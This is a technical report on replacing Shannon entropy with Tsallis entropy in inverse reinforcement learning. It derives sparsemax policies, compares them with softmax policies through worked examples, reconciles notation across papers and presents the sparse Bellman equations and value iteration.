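# Tsallis Entropy and Sparse Policies in Inverse Reinforcement Learning

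## Inferring rewards from behaviour, and the softmax assumption

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of finding a reward function that would explain an agent's recorded behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects a lot of it. The inverse problem arises when the reward is hard to write down but the behaviour is easy to demonstrate, and driving is the usual example. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) notes that even putting a peg into a hole has a non-trivial reward function when camera images are the only input.

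Inferring rewards from behaviour requires a model of how rewards produce behaviour. The standard choice is the softmax model, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its value, so every action, however bad, has a nonzero probability. The softmax comes from Shannon entropy, the usual measure of randomness. A line of work that began in 2017 replaces Shannon entropy with Tsallis entropy, a generalisation with one adjustable index. At index 2, the resulting policies give poor actions a probability of exactly zero. This report covers the softmax model first because the sparse model uses most of the same mathematics.

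### Markov decision processes

The formal setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). The agent starts in a state drawn from a distribution d(s). At each step, it takes an action a in its current state s, receives a reward r(s,a), and moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′|s,a), which does not depend on earlier states or actions. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, so later rewards count for less. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of taking action a in state s. The agent seeks the policy with the largest expected return, which is the expected discounted sum of rewards.

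V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards, and Q(s,a) is the expected return from s when the first action is a. For an optimal policy the two satisfy the Bellman equations:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = max_a Q(s,a)

Because the equations take the maximum over actions, there is an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same best action in a given state. When two actions tie for best, the equations don't determine how often the policy should choose each one.

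One more quantity turns up throughout the theory. The visitation measure ρ(s,a) is the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. The expected return is simply Σ ρ(s,a) r(s,a), which is linear in ρ, whereas it depends on π in a much more tangled way. The valid visitation measures are exactly the non-negative solutions of a linear bookkeeping equation,

Σ_a ρ(s,a) = d(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} T(s|s′,a′) ρ(s′,a′),

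in which visits to s equal starts in s plus discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Each valid ρ also belongs to just one policy, π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / Σ_{a′} ρ(s,a′), at least in the states that the agent can reach. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, rely on this correspondence to turn awkward problems over policies into convex problems over ρ, and then read the policy off at the end.

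### The inverse problem

In inverse reinforcement learning, the reward r is unknown, and the task is to infer it from demonstrations, which are sequences of states and actions from an expert with policy π_E. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes useless rewards. If every action in every state gives the same reward c, every policy has a return of c/(1−γ), so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a reward whose weights are all zero. Such a reward fits any expert and conveys no preference.

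Excluding constant rewards still leaves many quite different rewards that explain the same behaviour. Some of the differences are harmless. Multiplying r by a positive number preserves the ranking of policies. So does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for some function Φ of the state, because the added terms cancel along a trajectory, leaving only a term that depends on the starting state, which the agent does not control. But as Gleave and Toyer point out, many other differences do change the optimal policy, perhaps only in states that the expert never visited. A reward that differs in this way can reproduce the demonstrations perfectly and still lead an agent to act wrongly in new states.

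One response is to look for behaviour that scores as well as the expert's under the true reward, without having to identify that reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a), where φ might list a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, and θ is unknown. The expected return is then θ·E_π[φ], where E_π[φ] is the vector of expected discounted feature totals. If the learner's totals equal the expert's, their returns are equal too, whatever θ is. If the two vectors of totals are within a distance ε of each other and θ has length at most 1, the returns differ by at most ε. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses this argument to guarantee that its algorithm comes close to the expert's performance, even though it may never recover the expert's reward.

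Feature matching has its own gap. Many policies can have the same feature totals, and the method needs a rule for choosing among them.

### Maximum causal entropy

Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed what became the standard rule, which is to choose the most random policy that matches the expert's features. The measure of randomness is the causal entropy H(π) = E_π[−log π(a|s)], the expected discounted sum of the Shannon entropy of the action choice at each state visited. The intuition is that this policy makes no assumptions beyond the matched features. A more formal justification is that the maximum-entropy distribution minimises the worst-case expected log loss over all the true distributions consistent with the data.

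Ziebart's first version of maximum entropy IRL, from 2008, maximised the entropy of whole trajectories, which includes the environment's own randomness when transitions are random. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this extra part "bonus entropy". It biases the model towards actions with uncertain outcomes. In Gleave and Toyer's example, an agent can take a long, sure path to a goal or a shortcut that may drop it in a bad state. The trajectory version can give trajectories where the shortcut succeeds a high likelihood merely because their reward is high. Causal entropy avoids this bias by conditioning each action only on what the agent could know when it acted. The distinction is easy to overlook, and Gammelli and colleagues print the trajectory form for stochastic environments, with the transition probabilities multiplied in. New work still uses the causal form,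 for instance *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026).

The softmax drops out of the constrained problem in a few steps. First attach a multiplier to each feature constraint, which gives the objective

α H(π) + θ·(E_π[φ] − E_{π_E}[φ]).

The coefficient α sets the weight on entropy. For a fixed θ, the expert's term is constant, so the remaining problem is an MDP with reward θ·φ(s,a) plus a bonus for randomness, called a soft MDP. The method recovers a reward function because the multipliers that enforce the matching are also the reward's weights.

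In a single state the agent now chooses probabilities to maximise Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a) − α Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), subject to their summing to one. Setting the derivative for each action equal to a common constant gives log π(a|s) = Q(s,a)/α + constant, and so

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Σ_{a′} exp(Q(s,a′)/α)

V(s) = α log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/α)

while the equation for Q keeps its old form, with the new V inside it. Lee, Choi and Oh (2017), in *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization*, start from these same equations. The first line is the softmax policy. The second, the log-sum-exp, is a smooth stand-in for the maximum, and it tends to the maximum as α goes to zero.

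The algorithm then learns θ by repeated updates. At each step, it solves the soft equations for the current θ, computes the feature totals of the resulting policy, and shifts θ by a small multiple of the expert's totals minus the policy's. The weight on a feature therefore rises if the expert collects more of it than the policy does. Gleave and Toyer show that this difference is the same gradient as in maximum likelihood, where one picks θ to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible under the softmax policy (with discounting, later actions also count for less in the likelihood). Maximum likelihood also allows a neural network in place of the linear reward. The feature-matching justification then no longer holds, but the method appears to work well in practice.

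The entropy term also means that a constant reward can explain only an expert who acts uniformly at random. When the reward is constant, policies differ only in their entropy bonus, so the uniform policy is the only optimal one. Other ambiguities remain, including potential shaping.

### Adversarial imitation

Solving a soft MDP after every change to the reward takes a lot of computation and requires the transition probabilities, which are often unknown. Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) avoids both problems. It trains a discriminator D(s,a), a network with outputs between 0 and 1, to output 1 for state-action pairs from the learner and 0 for pairs from the expert. The learner's reward is −log D(s,a), which is high where the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's. Training alternates between updating the policy to increase this reward and updating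 the discriminator on fresh trajectories. In theory, the procedure minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learner's and the expert's visitation measures, minus an entropy bonus λH(π), and *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still states the objective in that form. Ho and Ermon's experiments mostly omitted the bonus, setting λ to zero on all but one of nine simulated control tasks. GAIL is also better at producing a policy than a reward, because if imitation were perfect, the best discriminator would output 1/2 everywhere and the reward would be constant.

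### A hundred bad actions

A softmax policy gives every action a positive probability, because an exponential is never zero. Gleave and Toyer count this as a strength, and it often is one for modelling people, who make mistakes. If a model gave any demonstrated action zero probability, the whole demonstration would have zero probability too. A softmax model can instead treat an occasional bad action as a random slip.

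The trouble starts when there are many bad actions to slip into. Take a state with one good action and 100 others, each worse by 3α. The softmax gives the good action

e³ / (e³ + 100) ≈ 20.1 / 120.1 ≈ 17%.

Each bad action gets only about 0.8% of the probability, but together they take 83%. The good action would get 67% if there were ten bad actions and 2% if there were a thousand, even though the quality of each action stays the same.

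This policy maximises the objective. Spreading probability over the bad actions reduces its average value by about 2.5α but adds an entropy bonus of about 4.3α, so it scores 1.8α higher than an agent that always takes the good action.

Lowering α can raise the good action's probability, but it also exaggerates the differences among good actions. To give the good action 90% against the same hundred competitors, the gap has to be about 6.8 times α instead of 3 times, so α must shrink to 44% of its old value. Two good actions whose values differ by the old α then split their probability nearly 10 to 1, up from 2.7 to 1. The required gap also still grows with the logarithm of the number of actions.

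Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward, so the fit can widen the gap without changing α, but this does not help much either. If the expert never takes the hundred bad actions, and the reward is flexible enough to lower their values separately, the likelihood keeps rising as those values fall, and no finite gap is best. How bad the actions look in the fitted reward then depends partly on how many there were and on when the optimisation stopped.

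Even a simple task can have a large action set if its actions are finely discretised. Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with a point moving on a plane that has four peaks of reward, where the action is a two-dimensional velocity. When they divided the same range of velocities into 49 actions instead of 9, the softmax policy fell further short of the optimal one, although the physical problem was unchanged. This is a single illustration from researchers proposing an alternative, but we would expect the same result from the arithmetic above.

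### Why not a deterministic policy?

Some experts have more than one good action. A model that always takes the best action can't represent them, even though it would be the simplest way to remove stray probability. *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning* (Lee, Choi and Oh, 2018) gives the example of drivers, who consistently keep their lane and their distance but in the same situation will sometimes overtake and sometimes not.

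Suppose that an expert passes slow cars on the left half of the time and on the right the other half. A deterministic policy can only pass on one side. If that side is the left, every demonstration of passing on the right has probability zero, and the learner's visitation measure cannot match the expert's. A reward under which left and right tie exactly does not help, because the ordinary Bellman equations then allow any mix of the two, including always left. A Gaussian with a single peak, a common choice for continuous actions, does even worse. When it is fitted to both manoeuvres, its peak lies between them, so the most likely action is to steer into the slow car.

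Learning only one route also has a practical disadvantage, because the vehicle has to plan again from scratch if an accident blocks that route. A vehicle that has learned two good routes can switch to the other.

So the model has to divide its probability among the good actions, however many there are in a given state, and give the rest none. Lee and colleagues do this with sparsemax, a function that subtracts a threshold from the actions' scores and sets any negative results to zero.

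## How Tsallis entropy produces exact zeros

Exact zeros appear even in a single decision. Suppose an agent has n actions with fixed values Q₁, …, Q_n and takes action a with probability p_a. In the softmax model, the agent picks the probabilities that maximise its average value, Σ p_a Q_a, plus α times their Shannon entropy. The sparse model changes only the entropy, from Shannon to Tsallis.

### Tsallis entropy

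Constantino Tsallis, a physicist, proposed his entropy in 1988 for systems that the usual statistical mechanics describes badly, such as gases whose particles interact over long distances. It has since spread to many parts of machine learning, as da Costa and Modenesi recount in *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The definition is

S(p) = k/(q−1) · (1 − Σ p_a^q),

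where q is the index and k is a positive constant that sets the scale. At q = 1 the formula is 0/0, but it has a limit there. Differentiating the top and the bottom with respect to q gives −Σ p_a^q log p_a and 1, so by L'Hôpital's rule the entropy tends to −k Σ p_a log p_a. With k = 1, this is Shannon entropy.

The sparse model of Lee and colleagues uses q = 2 and k = 1/2, which gives

S(p) = ½ (1 − Σ p_a²).

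Here Σ p_a² is the chance that two independent draws from the policy produce the same action, so the entropy is half the chance that they differ. The entropy is zero for a deterministic policy and ½(1 − 1/n) for a uniform policy over n actions.

This entropy stays below ½ however many actions there are, whereas the Shannon entropy of an even spread over n actions is log n, which grows without limit. In the earlier example of one good action and a hundred others, each worse by 3α, the softmax policy gave up about 2.5α of average value to gain entropy. The Tsallis bonus is always less than α/2, so it can't make up for a loss that large.

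Shannon and Tsallis entropy can also be treated as averages of a bonus for taking an unlikely action. For an action of probability p, the Shannon bonus is −log p and the Tsallis bonus is ½(1 − p). For a one-in-a-million action, the Shannon bonus is 13.8 and the Tsallis bonus is just under 0.5.

Unlike Shannon entropy, Tsallis entropy does not add up across independent choices. With q = 2 and k = 1/2, one fair coin flip has a Tsallis entropy of ¼, but two flips together have ⅜, not ½. The sparse model must therefore specify what to add over a sequence of decisions. Lee and colleagues use the causal Tsallis entropy W(π), the expected discounted sum of the entropies at the visited states, which is not the Tsallis entropy of the whole trajectory.

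### From the entropy to sparsemax

The agent's problem is now to maximise

Σ p_a Q_a + (α/2)(1 − Σ p_a²)

subject to Σ p_a = 1 and p_a ≥ 0 for every action. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend Lagrange multipliers to inequality constraints, characterise the solution. With a multiplier ν for the sum and a multiplier λ_a ≥ 0 for each constraint p_a ≥ 0, they are

Q_a − αp_a − ν + λ_a = 0 and λ_a p_a = 0.

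The second condition forces λ_a to be zero whenever p_a is positive. An action with positive probability therefore has p_a = (Q_a − ν)/α. For an action with zero probability, the first condition becomes λ_a = ν − Q_a, and since λ_a cannot be negative, Q_a must be at most ν. A single formula covers both cases:

p_a = max(Q_a/α − τ, 0), where τ = ν/α.

The threshold τ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective is strictly concave and the constraints are linear, so exactly one policy satisfies the conditions.

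The quantity Q_a − αp_a is the marginal gain from giving action a slightly more probability. At the optimum, every action with positive probability has the same marginal gain, ν. If an action's value Q_a is below ν, giving it any probability lowers the objective, because that probability has to come from actions with a higher marginal gain. Under Shannon entropy, the marginal gain is Q_a − α log p_a − α, which grows without limit as p_a approaches zero, so giving an action a small enough probability always raises the objective, however low its value. This is also why the softmax derivation could ignore the constraint p_a ≥ 0.

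Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, gave the function its name. They wanted it for classifiers and for attention, the part of a neural network that weights the pieces of its input, and they defined it geometrically. Write z = Q/α for the vector of scores. Completing the square turns the objective into

α · (−½ Σ (p_a − z_a)² + ½ Σ z_a² + ½),

and only the first term depends on p. The best policy is therefore the probability distribution closest to z in ordinary Euclidean distance. With three actions, the possible distributions form a triangle. Its corners are the deterministic policies, and each edge holds the policies that leave out one action. The nearest point to a score vector outside the triangle is often on an edge or at a corner, while a softmax policy is always strictly inside.

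Martins and Astudillo give a short procedure for finding the policy, based on a well-known result about such projections:

1. Divide the values by α and sort the resulting scores from largest to smallest, z₍₁₎ ≥ z₍₂₎ ≥ … ≥ z₍ₙ₎.
2. Find the support size K, which is the largest k with 1 + k·z₍ₖ₎ > z₍₁₎ + … + z₍ₖ₎.
3. Compute τ = (z₍₁₎ + … + z₍K₎ − 1)/K.
4. Subtract τ from every score and set any negative result to zero.

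The inequality for K holds when the k-th largest score exceeds the threshold computed from the top k scores alone. Sorting the scores takes most of the computing time.

For three actions with values Q = (1.0, 0.8, 0.1) and α = 0.5, the scores Q/α are (2, 1.6, 0.2). The inequality holds for k = 1 (3 > 2) and k = 2 (4.2 > 3.6) but fails for k = 3 (1.6 < 3.8), so K = 2. The threshold is τ = (3.6 − 1)/2 = 1.3, and the policy is (0.7, 0.3, 0). Softmax with the same α gives about (0.545, 0.365, 0.090).

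These numbers satisfy the KKT conditions. The first two actions have equal marginal gains, 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, and the third action's value of 0.1 is below that. The sparse policy has an average value of 0.94, compared with 0.846 for the softmax policy. With the entropy bonus, the sparse policy's objective is 1.045. This maximum equals α times spmax evaluated at the scores, where spmax is the function that replaces the log-sum-exp.

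The cutoff is 0.65, so the third action could have any value at or below 0.65 without changing the policy. A hundred copies of the third action would not change the policy either.

### How α sets the size of the support

The inequality for K becomes more informative after a little rearrangement. In terms of the original values, Lee and colleagues write it as α + kQ₍ₖ₎ > Q₍₁₎ + … + Q₍ₖ₎. Moving the values to one side gives

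(Q₍₁₎ − Q₍ₖ₎) + (Q₍₂₎ − Q₍ₖ₎) + … + (Q₍ₖ₋₁₎ − Q₍ₖ₎) < α.

An action has positive probability exactly when the gaps between it and each better action add up to less than α. In the example, the second action is 0.2 behind the first, so it has positive probability once α exceeds 0.2. The third is 0.9 behind the first and 0.7 behind the second, so it has positive probability once α exceeds their sum, 1.6.

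| α | Sparsemax policy | Softmax policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.725, 0.267, 0.008) |
| 0.5 | (0.7, 0.3, 0) | (0.545, 0.365, 0.090) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | (0.449, 0.368, 0.183) |
| 2 | (0.517, 0.417, 0.067) | (0.393, 0.356, 0.251) |

α weights a different entropy in each column, so the same α does not give the same amount of randomness in both. Both columns go from nearly or fully deterministic towards uniform as α grows.

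Actions that tie for best get equal probability at every positive α. Suppose passing a slow car on the left or right is worth 1 and staying behind it is worth 0.7. Each pass is worth 0.3 more than staying behind, and these two differences add up to 0.6. For any positive α up to 0.6, the policy therefore passes on each side with probability exactly one half and never stays behind. Martins and Astudillo state more generally that the policy is uniform over the best actions whenever α is at most the number of best actions times the gap in value to the next best. Softmax only approaches this policy as α goes to zero.

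The number of actions can still matter when the inferior ones are close enough to enter the support. Take one good action and n others, each worse by g, with g smaller than α. Because the others are tied, the rule includes all of them or none, and here it includes them all. The good action then has probability g/α + (1 − g/α)/(n + 1). With a hundred others and g = α/2, that is 50.5%, and the others get about 0.5% each, or nearly half in total. With the same numbers, softmax gives the good action only 1.6%. In the sparse model, the good action's probability never falls below g/α, however many competitors there are.

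### Choosing between two actions

With two actions, the rule simplifies further. If both have positive probability, subtracting one formula from the other gives p₁ − p₂ = (Q₁ − Q₂)/α. Since the probabilities sum to one,

p₁ = 1/2 + (Q₁ − Q₂)/(2α),

until the gap reaches α in either direction, after which p₁ stays at 1 or 0. The graph is a straight ramp between two flat pieces, which Martins and Astudillo describe as a hard version of the sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that softmax produces for two actions.

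The ramp has a slope of 1/(2α), while the sigmoid's slope peaks at 1/(4α), where the two values are equal. For the same α, sparsemax is therefore twice as sensitive as softmax to a small difference in value. With α = 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, sparsemax assigns the better action a probability of 70%, and softmax assigns it 60%. An error in an estimated value also moves the sparse policy twice as far when the two actions are nearly equal in value, but has no effect when the gap is well above α.

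Halving the softmax coefficient therefore removes the part of the difference between the two models that comes from scale, but not the difference in their tails. At a gap of α, a softmax with coefficient α/2 still takes the worse action 12% of the time, while the sparse policy never takes it.

With more than two actions, softmax still sets the ratio of two actions' probabilities by the difference in their values. In the running example, p₁/p₂ is e^0.4, or about 1.49, whatever other actions are available. Sparsemax instead keeps the difference p₁ − p₂ at 0.4 as long as both actions are in the support. If a good new action is added, both probabilities fall by the same amount, unless the weaker action's probability reaches zero.

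### The slope at zero probability

Index 2 is not the only one that allows zeros. What matters is how fast the entropy rises as an action's probability leaves zero. Since the probabilities sum to one, the Tsallis entropy is a sum of one term per action,

f(p) = k/(q−1) · (p − p^q), with slope f′(p) = k/(q−1) · (1 − q p^(q−1)).

When q is above 1, p^(q−1) vanishes at p = 0 and the slope there is k/(q−1), which is finite. When q is between 0 and 1, p^(q−1) goes to infinity as p approaches 0, and so does the slope. At q = 1 with k = 1, the slope is −log p − 1, which is also infinite at zero. If the slope is infinite, the bonus from giving an action a small enough probability outweighs any finite loss of value, so every action stays in the support. *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yang and Zhang, 2019) proves this for a broad class of entropy-like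 bonuses. It also shows that a finite slope permits zeros but doesn't guarantee them, because a large enough α still spreads the policy over every action.

For two actions, the exact point at which the worse one vanishes follows from comparing marginal gains. Suppose that the first action has all the probability. The entropy's slope is k/(q−1) · (1 − q) = −k at the first action, where p = 1, and k/(q−1) at the second, where p = 0. Moving a little probability to the second action therefore adds α(k/(q−1) + k) = αkq/(q−1) of entropy bonus per unit moved and costs Q₁ − Q₂. The second action stays at zero once the gap is at least

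αkq/(q−1).

With k = 1/2, this is α at q = 2 (as before), 1.5α at q = 1.5, 5.5α at q = 1.1 and 50.5α at q = 1.01. An index just above 1 therefore allows zeros in principle, but in practice the policy would look much like a softmax.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Tsallis Reinforcement Learning*, show that as q goes to infinity the policy approaches the greedy one, and they describe it as becoming sparser. By the formula above, however, the gap required for zero probability falls only to αk, so an action closer than that to the best keeps a positive probability at every finite q, though a large q makes it small. With α = k = 1, q = 100 and a gap of 0.5, the worse of two actions still has a probability of about 0.7%.

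Mathematicians call a regularizer steep if its slope becomes infinite at the boundary of the set of probability distributions, where some probability is zero. The regularizer here is the negative of the entropy, which penalizes the agent for being predictable. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) gives the negative Shannon entropy as the classic steep example and a quadratic penalty as the standard non-steep one. Using Tsallis entropy of index 2 amounts to using a quadratic penalty. In inverse reinforcement learning, *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) assumes a steep regularizer, which ensures that the expert gives every action some probability.

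The same condition appears in classification, where one can build a training loss from a regularizer. *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses* (2019) links sparse predictions to a separation margin, a finite lead in score beyond which a correctly classified example has a loss of exactly zero. *Any-stepsize Gradient Descent for Separable Data under Fenchel-Young Losses* (2025) notes that, with two classes, a differentiable regularizer has such a margin only if its derivative stays bounded near the boundary.

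Li and colleagues also obtain exact zeros from bonuses based on cosines and exponentials, which, like Tsallis entropy, have finite slopes at zero. The sum of two non-steep regularizers is also non-steep. But adding any positive amount of Shannon entropy, for example to stabilise training, makes the total steep and removes every exact zero. The model is then no longer strictly sparse, though the restored probabilities may be tiny if the amount is small.

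Between softmax and sparsemax there is a continuous family, which Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, named entmax. They built it for language models and scaled the entropy with k = 1/q, so for q > 1 the solution is

p_a = max((q−1)z_a − τ, 0)^(1/(q−1)),

again with the τ that makes the probabilities sum to one. At q = 2 the outer power disappears and sparsemax remains. At q = 1.5 the formula squares the surplus. In the running example, half the scores are (1, 0.8, 0.1), the threshold is 0.2, and the probabilities are 0.8² and 0.6², giving (0.64, 0.36, 0). The third action would need a value above 0.2 to enter, compared with 0.65 under sparsemax. The lower index also rounds off the corners of the two-action ramp, so a probability approaches zero gradually instead of hitting it at full slope.

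When generating the past participle of "draw", one of their trained models gave non-zero probability to exactly three strings and zero to all others. The three included "drawn" and the regular but wrong "drawed".

The usual reason for choosing q = 2 in reinforcement learning is that it makes the equation for τ linear. Peters and colleagues found an exact method for q = 1.5, where the equation is quadratic once the support is known. Their method predates *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), who knew of closed forms only for q = 1, 2 and infinity. Most other indices require a numerical search for τ.

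### Conventions that differ between papers

Papers on this subject often write the same model in incompatible ways. The simplest difference is the scale k.

| Source | Symbol for the index | k | Gap at which the worse of two actions vanishes, index 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, sparse MDP | fixed at 2 | 1/2 | α |
| Peters and colleagues | α | 1/q | α |
| Lee, Kim and colleagues | q | 1 | 2α |
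| da Costa and Modenesi | q | 1 | 2α |
| Li and colleagues, Jeon and colleagues | q | any positive number | 2αk |

In the last column, α is always the weight on the entropy, although Peters and colleagues use α for the index. For a given index, α and k affect the policy only through their product, so switching from k = 1/2 to k = 1 has the same effect as doubling α. In the running example, this changes the policy from (0.7, 0.3, 0) to (0.6, 0.4, 0). Da Costa and Modenesi warn about this effect in a footnote, noting that their version of the entropy gives entmax of z/q instead of entmax of z.

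The index causes more trouble. Many papers write the policy with a q-exponential, a generalisation of the exponential function. In da Costa and Modenesi's survey it is

exp_q(x) = max(1 + (1−q)x, 0)^(1/(1−q)).

Tsallis entropy of index q leads to a policy with the power 1/(q−1), as in the entmax formula, so the matching exponential is exp_{2−q}, not exp_q. Lee, Kim and colleagues avoid this mismatch in the index by defining their q-exponential with q−1 in place of 1−q. They say in a footnote that replacing q by 2−q recovers the original definitions, but only the exponential and logarithm need the replacement, because their entropy is already the standard one with k = 1.

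The survey does not make this adjustment. It gives the optimal policy as proportional to exp_q(Q/α), in this report's notation, and correctly states that the sparse model is the case q = 2. But under the survey's definition, exp₂(x) is 1/(1−x), which is never zero for x below 1 and is infinite at x = 1. Two of the running example's scores, 2 and 1.6, are above 1. Subtracting 2 from every score, which should not change the policy, gives (0, −0.4, −1.8), all below 1. The formula then gives probabilities of about (0.483, 0.345, 0.172), so the worst action gets nearly twice its softmax probability instead of zero.

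Correcting the index to 2−q = 0 is not enough, because "proportional to" means dividing by a sum, and the resulting policy then changes when an arbitrary constant is added to every score. The function exp₀(x) is max(1 + x, 0). Applying it to the shifted scores and dividing by the total gives (0.625, 0.375, 0), while the original scores give about (0.441, 0.382, 0.176), with no zeros.

Softmax avoids this problem because e^(x−c) equals e^x times a constant, so dividing by a sum is the same as subtracting a number from every score. For any other index the two operations differ, and the sparse policy requires the subtraction. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) writes the rule with both corrections, using the index 2−q and subtracting from every score the constant c that makes the results sum to one. In the running example c is 2.3, so the shifted scores are (−0.3, −0.7,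 −2.1), and exp₀ maps them to (0.7, 0.3, 0).

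## How the Bellman equations change

In a single decision, the values Q₁, …, Q_n are fixed numbers. In a sequence of decisions, the value of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards, including how randomly it behaves. Lee and colleagues define the sparse MDP as the problem of finding the policy that maximises

E_π[r(s,a)] + α W(π),

where E_π is an expected discounted sum and W(π) = E_π[½(1 − π(a|s))] is the causal Tsallis entropy. The soft MDP has the same form, with the Shannon version H(π) in place of W(π).

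### The sparse Bellman equations

Changing the policy in one state also changes which states the agent reaches later, but the effect on the objective is still simple. Lee and colleagues show that the derivative of the objective with respect to π(a|s) is

ρ(s) · (Q(s,a) + α/2 − απ(a|s)),

where ρ(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s. The part Q(s,a) − απ(a|s) is the marginal gain from the single-decision problem, and both ρ(s) and α/2 are the same for every action in s. The optimal policy in each visited state is therefore the sparsemax of Q(s,·)/α, as before. If the agent never visits s, then ρ(s) is zero and any policy there satisfies the condition. The Bellman equations apply the sparsemax rule in those states too.

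In both models the action values satisfy

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′|s,a) V(s′).

The other two equations differ:

| | Soft MDP | Sparse MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Value V(s) | α log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/α) | α spmax(Q(s,·)/α) |
| Probability of action a | exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Σ_{a′} exp(Q(s,a′)/α) | max(Q(s,a)/α − τ(s), 0) |

Here τ(s) is the sparsemax threshold for the scores in state s, and

spmax(z) = ½ Σ (z_a² − τ²) + ½,

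with the sum running over the support. To derive this, write z = Q(s,·)/α and add up the average value and the entropy bonus, both divided by α:

V(s)/α = Σ π_a z_a + ½(1 − Σ π_a²) = Σ π_a (z_a − ½π_a) + ½.

On the support, π_a = z_a − τ, so z_a − ½π_a = ½(z_a + τ). Each term of the sum is then ½(z_a − τ)(z_a + τ) = ½(z_a² − τ²).

In the running example, Q = (1.0, 0.8, 0.1) and α = 0.5, so the scores in the support are 2 and 1.6 and the threshold is 1.3. The formula gives spmax = ½(4 + 2.56 − 2 × 1.69) + ½ = 2.09, and V = 0.5 × 2.09 = 1.045. For the same values, the log-sum-exp gives about 1.304, and the true maximum is 1.

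A general formula in Jeon and colleagues' paper provides a second check. For this entropy, the formula becomes V = ν + (α/2)(1 + Σ π_a²), where ν is the value below which an action gets zero probability. With α = 0.5, ν = 0.65 and the policy (0.7, 0.3, 0), V = 0.65 + 0.25 × 1.58 = 1.045.

When the support contains two actions whose values differ by g, the sparse value simplifies to

V(s) = max_a Q(s,a) + (α − g)²/(4α).

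In the example, V(s) exceeds the maximum by 0.3²/2 = 0.045. This excess shrinks to zero as g approaches α, and when the best action's value is at least α above every other action's, V(s) is exactly the maximum, as in the ordinary Bellman equation. The log-sum-exp exceeds the maximum whenever there are at least two actions.

With any number of actions n, spmax stays within fixed distances of the maximum:

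max(Q) ≤ α spmax(Q/α) ≤ max(Q) + α(n−1)/(2n).

The lower bound holds because the agent could always take the best action with certainty, which gives an entropy bonus of zero. The upper bound holds because no policy has an average value above the maximum or an entropy above that of the uniform policy. The upper bound is exact when all the actions tie. For the log-sum-exp, the corresponding upper bound is max(Q) + α log n. The lower bound is correct, but the longer algebraic proof by Lee and colleagues ends with an expression that contains an extra term, (K−1)²/(2K), where K is the support size. With two scores of zero, that expression exceeds the maximum by ½ instead of ¼.

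Any excess in V(s′) also raises the Q-values of the actions that lead to s′, so it affects earlier choices. Suppose an agent can move to state X or state Y and then acts once more, with γ = 0.9 and no reward for the move itself. X has one good action, worth 1, and a hundred bad ones, each worth 1 − 3α. Y has a single action, worth 1 + α, so Y is the better state. In the sparse model, X has a value of exactly 1 and the agent moves to Y 95% of the time. In the soft model, X has a value of 1 + 1.79α because the hundred bad actions add entropy, and the agent moves to X 67% of the time.

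### Sparse value iteration

V depends on Q and Q depends on V, so an algorithm has to solve the equations together. Sparse value iteration starts from any guess x for the values and repeatedly replaces it with Ux, where

(Ux)(s) = α spmax((r(s,·) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′|s,·) x(s′)) / α).

Convergence follows from two properties of U, which are easy to see if we write the sparse value as a maximum over policies: α spmax(Q/α) = max_p [Σ p_a Q_a + (α/2)(1 − Σ p_a²)].

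**Monotonicity.** If x ≤ y in every state, then Ux ≤ Uy in every state. Replacing x with y cannot lower any Q-value, so for each fixed p the expression in brackets does not decrease, and neither does its maximum over p.

Adding a constant c to x in every state adds γc to Ux. This is because every Q-value rises by γc and the probabilities sum to one, so the expression rises by γc for every p.

Now let M be the largest difference between two guesses x and y in any state, so that y − M ≤ x ≤ y + M. Applying U to all three and using both properties gives

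Uy − γM ≤ Ux ≤ Uy + γM.

The largest difference is now at most γM. A map that multiplies every distance by at most γ is a γ-contraction. By the Banach fixed-point theorem, it has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly converges to that point from any start. After i steps, the error is at most γ^i times the initial error. Cutting the error by a factor of 1,000 takes at most 66 steps when γ = 0.9 and 688 when γ = 0.99. Ordinary and soft value iteration have the same guarantee.

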